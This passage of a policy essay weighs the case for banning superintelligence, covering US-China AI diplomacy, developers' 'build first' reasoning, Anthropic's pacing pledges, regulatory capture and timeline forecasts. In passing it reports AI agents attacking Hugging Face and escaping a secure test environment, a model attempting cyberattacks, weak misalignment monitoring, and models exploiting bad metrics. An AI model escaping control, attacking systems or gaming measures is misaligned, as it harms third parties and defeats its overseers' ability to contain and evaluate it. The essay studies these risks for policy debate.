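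There are equally good reasons for doubt. The official statements in MIRI's collection ask for rules, monitoring and emergency systems, which China could support while building as fast as it can. None of them proposes to prohibit superintelligence. Chinese leaders also prefer to work through the United Nations, and the Trump administration does not. A country that is behind can gain by asking the country ahead to slow down, even if it does not intend to stop. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators suspect the United States of the same tactic, claiming that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

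Past negotiations were slow. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Almost nobody wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require both countries to give up something they value. Sullivan also points out that several competing companies develop American AI, so more people have to accept a deal than in the Cold War nuclear talks.

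China could be more willing to agree to a ban because it is the weaker competitor. If the winner controls the system and the United States is likely to win, a race is worth less to China than the 2 points in the table, while a mutual ban is still worth 3. But an agreement that froze AI where it is now would preserve the American lead, and Chinese negotiators might demand more chips or an end to export controls in return.

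### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start the Trump administration's first dialogue on AI with the Chinese government, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

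The Washington summit in September produced the clearest written result. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November. Both governments confirmed that they had also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The fact sheet does not define an incident. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that China said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither government promised to limit what its companies build.

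The two leaders took different public positions. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The contrast was similar in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

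Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that the leaders had also agreed on military AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would not restrict superintelligence in any case, because a country could build a superintelligence and still require a general to approve each attack. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

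The talks so far give little reason to expect a treaty soon. They do show that both governments will discuss AI risks while they compete, and an incident channel could be a first step towards a stronger agreement. The American position is currently at least as large an obstacle to a joint ban as the Chinese one, because Xi has asked for global rules of some kind and Trump has rejected them.

### Whether anyone would win

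Supporters of a ban reply that if nobody can control a superintelligence, neither China nor the United States would gain anything lasting by building one first. A 2026 opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News makes the point in its title, *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence*. The premise that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one would then make no difference, since neither government would control it.

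The reply assumes that control will fail. If it succeeds, anyone who values political freedom will find it hard to dismiss the premise that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one. China has no competitive elections or independent courts that could restrain a government with a superintelligence. American institutions might also fail to restrain a president who had one, but opponents could at least try to use them. Chinese leaders presumably see an American victory as the worse result, so the same reasoning gives each country a motive to race.

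The developer's nationality could matter even if it is uncertain whether anyone can control superintelligence, because some developers take more care than others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. These tests concern misuse by customers, so they are only indirect evidence of how Chinese companies would handle a system that might escape. Zhipu and Moonshot, which developed the two models, also publish their models' weights, and nobody could recall a dangerous system released that way.

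A race probably makes superintelligence harder for both countries to control. With a lead of seven months, an American company could spend at most seven months on extra safety work before a Chinese rival caught up. National-security critics can fairly answer that this is a reason to protect the lead and tighten the chip controls that help maintain it. But the extra time reduces the danger only if it is used for safety, and a government that thinks the winner takes everything will be tempted to use it to get further ahead.

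The two governments' beliefs about whether a superintelligence can be controlled may matter more than whether it actually can be. If Washington concluded that nobody could control one while Beijing remained confident, China would keep building and an American ban would not prevent the disaster it was meant to prevent. American supporters of a ban therefore have a strong interest in convincing Chinese officials as well as Congress. Evidence would help more than diplomatic language, and the incident channel could supply some of it. If an AI system escaped its developers' control in one country, a frank account of what happened would give the other country a reason to doubt its own controls. This would require each government to admit embarrassing failures, and neither has yet said which failures it would report.

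## Whether careful developers should build it first

AI companies argue, much as governments do about China, that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, the world will be safer if a developer who takes the danger seriously builds it first. By this reasoning, a ban that only careful companies obeyed would do harm, because it would leave development to the careless ones.

### How the developers make the case

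OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in its 2018 charter. The company said it had to stay at the leading edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would give it too little influence. It also worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival deserved help, and it is still competing with all of its rivals.

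Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers very dangerous "a calculated bet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he wanted to lower the risk from the whole industry by showing that careful methods were practical. Other companies could adopt Anthropic's published safety research, and those that lost recruits to Anthropic would copy whatever had drawn people there. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

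Amodei's views on slowing down have changed quickly. In January, he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By June he wanted compulsory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to slow down. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now favored slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the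 entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer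 believed AI could be built safely.

The general pause Amodei rejects is broader than the ban the 2025 statement calls for. The two positions still differ over superintelligence. Amodei's law would let a company build superintelligence if it observed the waiting periods and the government did not block it, while the statement would also require scientific agreement and public support.

The other leading developers have moved in the same direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to prove their safeguards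 before crossing each threshold. Their proposal is closer to a conditional ban than Amodei's plan. Altman and Brockman also warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, a careful developer's skill at alignment would not be enough to ensure human control.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that such a mechanism would require well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries".

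### When building first lowers the risk

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds superintelligence, and *s* the risk if somebody else does. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else builds it if the careful developer abstains, and *a* the risk that the careful developer adds by speeding up the race. Building first is safer when

*r* + *a* < *q* × *s*.

If *r* is 10%, *s* is 20% and *q* is 0.9, abstaining leaves a risk of 18%, so building first is safer if *a* is below 8 percentage points.

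A ban works by lowering *q*. If it cuts *q* to 0.4, the risk from abstaining falls to 8%, and the argument for building first fails even if *a* is zero. With these figures, the ban only has to bring *q* below one half, so it could still be the safer choice even if it were broken fairly often.

A critic could answer that anyone who defied a ban would be unusually reckless, which would raise *s*. The table gives the largest *a*, in percentage points, at which building first is still safer when *r* is 10%.

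| Chance that another developer builds | *s* = 20% | *s* = 30% | *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.4 | None | 2 | 10 |

The argument can therefore still hold when some people break the ban, if those people are dangerous enough. But it can't be used to show that a ban would fail, because a high *q* is one of its assumptions. A developer who opposes a ban on the grounds that superintelligence is coming regardless has assumed that the ban won't work. The developer also has some influence over *q*, since a law is more likely to pass if the leading companies support it.

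The inequality counts only catastrophe, so it ignores the benefits of superintelligence and the value of extra time. It also treats the four quantities as known, although nobody has measured any of them, and the company that would profit from building usually estimates *r* itself. Nate Soares complains in So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

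A more serious problem is that the inequality assumes nobody else builds a dangerous system after the careful developer succeeds. If the others carry on exactly as before, the original figures give a total risk of 10% plus 18% of the remaining 90%, or about 26%, compared with 18% from abstaining. Building first helps only if the first system can stop the later ones or protect people from them.

Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) suspects from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of AI to make the world secure. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top contradicts this. A company that used superintelligence to stop all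 its rivals would hold the kind of unchecked power that Ball fears a ban would give to a licensed monopoly.

Amodei's own version of the argument depends less on finishing first. If Anthropic's example persuaded other companies to take more care and reduced *s* from 20% to 12%, the risk from those companies would fall from 18% to about 11%, even if one of them finished first. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices. Setting an example is a good reason for a careful company to work on frontier AI but a weak objection to banning superintelligence, because the company could set the same example with the ordinary models that the 2025 statement would leave legal.

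### What racing does to safety

The hardest quantity to estimate is *a*. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the race as a game to study how competition affects safety.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.3. Teams differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whichever team wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

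When capability also runs from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, each of *n* teams settles on a safety level of 1/*n* if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team's capability is public, the leading team is only as cautious as it can be without letting the second team overtake it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. The average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), so in this case the leading team's average safety level is too.

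| Teams | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Average chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A race usually becomes more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know how their rivals are doing. If the race is close, the leader can see that a little more caution would make it lose. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and care little about who wins, because a larger field is more likely to include a team capable enough to be safe and still win.

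A careful developer that enters the race is an extra team. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each started by people who thought they would take more care than the existing companies. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's lead, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI after co-founding OpenAI. Some of these companies may still have lowered the risk by improving everybody's methods, an effect the model leaves out.

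The model does support one part of the developers' case, since a large lead lets the leader be cautious. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. But CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters, which would leave little time for caution.

The model's result about information is awkward for supporters of a ban as well as for its critics. Inspectors can't enforce a ban without knowing what each company is doing, but in the model the same knowledge makes an unrestricted race more dangerous. The model includes no government and no way for teams to make binding agreements, so it doesn't cover a race in which the knowledge is used to enforce limits. It does suggest that publishing details of a company's progress before any limits are in place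 could make a race more dangerous.

### Whether Anthropic is careful enough

Anthropic is the obvious test of the argument because no leading company has made caution more central to its reputation. In 2023 it adopted a policy of pausing training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

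This is the build-first argument applied to a company's own promises. The reasoning is sound if *q* is close to 1, but it makes any promise to stop very weak, since the company can nearly always point to a less careful rival. It also supports a law that binds everybody. Sanders and Casar cite the companies' broken promises as a reason for their bill, and Amodei now says that only legislation can make all companies comply.

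METR provided better evidence in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

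The value of *r* in the inequality is therefore still unknown for any system powerful enough to matter. A model's limited ability is a good reason to call it safe today, but that reason will not apply to a superintelligence. The review also does not show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, since Anthropic invited scrutiny that could expose such problems.

The harshest public criticism of Anthropic came on 18 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised. The statement says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape control "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that favour itself. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signers,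 along with the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. Tegmark, Soares and Marcus also signed. The breadth of this coalition is poor evidence for a ban, because people who want AI to go faster and people who want to ban superintelligence can agree about Anthropic's branding without agreeing about what should replace its strategy.

In an essay twelve days later, Amodei concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but argues that its record supports its strategy and that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. As new evidence, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the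 delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Slowing down had a real benefit, but a company that advertises its caution still had many security issues to fix.

The 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what each measure would achieve. His figures are medians from very uncertain distributions.

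| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, postponing the next training run causes a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years.

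Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that one can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough, which is a fair summary of the company. In the inequality, being better than the alternatives means that *r* is less than *s*, which is plausible. But if *a* is zero, the ban is still safer whenever *q* is below *r*/*s*. For a developer half as dangerous as its rivals, that threshold is 50%. If *r* were 40% and *s* 50%, it would be 80%, and even a weak ban would be safer than letting the careful company build.

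### Stopping alone

A company could also lower the risk by stopping before any law requires it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a post that started a long dispute in November. He supports a global pause but wants to keep a fallback in which careful companies build the largest lead they can, use that lead to make one system safe, and release the system just before less careful rivals catch up.

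Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to the same plan as the openly nationalistic case for racing, in which people who are sure they are the good side speed up so that the bad side can't win. If every developer reasons this way, they all accelerate. Buterin's criticism is strong when each company has similar grounds for trusting itself. A company with much better evidence of its own safety could reply that its case is different, but METR's review suggests nobody has such evidence yet.

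In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a developer on course to destroy the world should stop whatever the others do. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to disaster, Anthropic's 14-day waits would postpone it by 84 days. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Both men put the burden of proof on the builder, whereas the inequality compares building and abstaining by their results.

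In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody did, it would resume. This would test the claim that others will build superintelligence regardless. The company would lose part of its lead, which may be only weeks, but it wouldn't have to promise to stop permanently.

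Irving points out that under the usual alternative, a promise to pause if others do, companies would have to decide whether their rivals had met the condition, and they rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. His own plan has a similar problem, because the company must decide how long to wait for a response. Investors who had just bought its shares would probably favour a short wait. But companies can pause training. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was doing so for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment.

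### Regulatory capture

Critics of the companies' proposals suspect the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of official approval. Sacks doubts that the danger is as great as the companies say, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic".

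Sacks is right that no law prevents Anthropic from waiting 60 days instead of 14. But liability is a poor substitute for a ban. It compensates people after they are harmed, so it cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to bring a lawsuit or no company to pay damages. It also applies mainly to products that reach customers, and a superintelligence could escape before it goes on sale.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation but does not want Amodei to design it, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. A limit on progress could protect the leader's position, depending on its design. A waiting period that applies only to models beyond the current frontier would hurt the leader most, since its competitors could use the time to catch up. Expensive audits would favor rich companies over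 start-ups, although Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, gave the critics more to object to. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered that a company's opening draft shows what it is willing to settle for. That is a reasonable inference about Anthropic's lobbying, but it doesn't show that Amodei's later and stronger proposals are insincere.

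Capture could also happen after a law passed. Alek Westover, in the post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), considers a system in which a company may deploy a model once it has convinced outside auditors that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a dangerous model, so the auditors would have to rely on loose judgment while the companies pressed them to agree. Westover expects the companies to carry on much as before, "now with a stamp of approval". A flat ban on superintelligence gives companies less to capture because it involves no approvals. A conditional ban has the same weakness as Westover's system when somebody must decide whether to lift it.

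### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by endorsing Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, who fears that AI will "spin out of human control" if private agreements between profit-making companies govern its safety.

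The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Rivals who publicly support the same idea may each have decided to do so separately, and none of the public statements set a date or a rate of progress. But an effective slowdown would need a detailed pact to delay models, which would be much easier to challenge in court. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

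The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and American law generally protects firms that lobby together. Companies also would not be conspiring if they all obeyed the same statute. A developer who wants everyone to slow down therefore has a practical reason to prefer a law, whether a ban or Amodei's speed limit, to a private agreement. Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation, so for now they can slow down separately or risk more lawsuits by slowing down together.

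## Whether it is too early to ban a technology that may be distant

Amodei and Altman asked for limits this autumn because they thought dangerous systems might be close. Many opponents of a ban think such systems are not close and that a law against superintelligence would be premature. Critics who call a ban premature may mean that superintelligence is impossible, that it is possible but far off, or that nobody knows enough about its form to regulate it.

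### Impossible or incoherent

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, comes close to the view that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. When Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, suggested that Jordan had long considered it absurd, he answered that it was "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term". Jordan attributes to Geoffrey Hinton the argument that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn would produce exponential growth and then superintelligence. He finds none of these steps credible.

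Superintelligence could still be possible even if Hinton is wrong at every step. The 2025 statement defines it by how well a system performs, regardless of how the system works. Human brains already perform every task the definition covers, so to prove superintelligence impossible, someone would have to identify something a brain can do that no machine ever could. Even Ball, who opposes the statement, told Tegmark that dangerous AI systems are "not disallowed by the laws of physics", according to The Cognitive Revolution.

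A ban on something impossible would still have the drawback of taking up attention. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the vocabulary of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails regulation. Jordan doesn't mind people discussing science fiction, but thinks it is very harmful when it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI.

Some people who dismiss superintelligence still object to companies pursuing it. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack negligent. He compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. He now believes that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour.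 Someone who agreed with him could support a ban on trying to build superintelligence because the attempt can cause harm even if it cannot succeed.

### Possible but far off

More critics accept that superintelligence is possible but doubt that it is near. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI will eventually surpass people and still expect this to take decades.

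Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the Hugging Face attack was preventable and that OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". His best argument is that AI which depends on its training data does not understand the physical world well enough. He thinks such understanding will take a new kind of system that can predict what happens next in its surroundings. He also expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so that no all-powerful system could appear suddenly.

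LeCun has not changed his mind, but he now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that outside those fields, current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so the exception covers much of the work that could produce the new kind of system he wants.

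*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, published by the think tank Brookings in February 2026, used a different argument to defend selling more advanced chips to China. It held that scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power, seemed "to have hit a wall", with "no dramatic breakthroughs", and that future progress would come from useful applications. The prediction about applications was reasonable, but the breakthroughs arrived within the year.

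*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for a slow transition. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, and not to a separate species. Narayanan compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, but he thinks the main obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory, where faster research cannot remove them.

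When Anthropic published its estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development, Narayanan warned against reading it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between well-defined tasks.

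Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In September, he wrote that a fully closed loop of AI building AI could upset the balance between human and machine control, and called such a loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence. He has not endorsed a ban, but his view fits Casar's proposed "skinny bill" better than it fits the claim that all such laws are premature.

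### Too uncertain to regulate

Daniel Castro argued that calls for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence" in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, a December 2025 summary of his essay for The Dispatch. He preferred monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. He also said that superintelligent systems do not exist and may never resemble the visions that frighten people, according to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*.

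By September 2026, Castro was objecting that the US bill would help China in a technology he expects to matter for decades. He can consistently believe that advanced AI will be decisive and that fears about it are speculative. But if he can predict that it will matter for decades, he will find it harder to argue that its dangers are too uncertain to consider.

Ball argues that rules should wait until people have experience with a technology. In the United States, he told Tegmark, people normally build a technology, gain experience of it and sue over the first harms. Industry then agrees on standards, and governments eventually write them into law. He thinks officials who write standards without this experience tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones. He expected standards for general AI to develop over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence had arrived.

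Tegmark agreed that this approach worked for cars, since people died in early ones and governments later required seat belts. But he argued that it fails when even one mistake is too many, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs and face lawsuits only after causing harm. Ball had already conceded part of this, saying that if an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the damage unpaid. He accepts that governments may need to act in advance against such extreme risks, but he doubts that superintelligence is likely to be one.

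### What the proofs show

In the past year, the strongest evidence of fast progress has come from mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This autumn, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

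Earlier this year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Largely because of these results, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are much weaker evidence about its ability at "essentially all cognitive tasks". A proof is either valid or not, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from reliable feedback. Nobody can check a business strategy or a peace negotiation that way. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems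 but cannot be his video editor. He thinks current AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

Patel's forecast depends on AI research being more like proving theorems than like editing videos. Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of solved problems, but AI companies mainly want methods that work. They can also measure success, such as by testing how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to exploit bad ones. Patel replies that real advances improve results on many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to generate images well too.

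Even if Patel is right about research, an AI that is an excellent researcher is not yet a superintelligence. It would still have to build systems that excel at work with slow or ambiguous feedback. Mathematics offers little evidence about whether that would take months or decades.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A straight-line projection of recent progress, which assumes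 no further acceleration, reaches that point by the end of 2027. Another projection, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, reaches it in mid-2028.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

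Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects superintelligence to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), he doubted that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He also thinks it is too early for a pause.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Estimate |
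|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The estimates are not strictly comparable, and some describe systems that fall short of the statement's definition.

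The shorter forecasts have serious critics. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) now argues that those findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they cannot show how quickly an automated AI researcher would lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain a good part of the acceleration.

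Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which ran as high as 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI, which he finds implausible. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2, and he calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, so AI's total effect could be larger.

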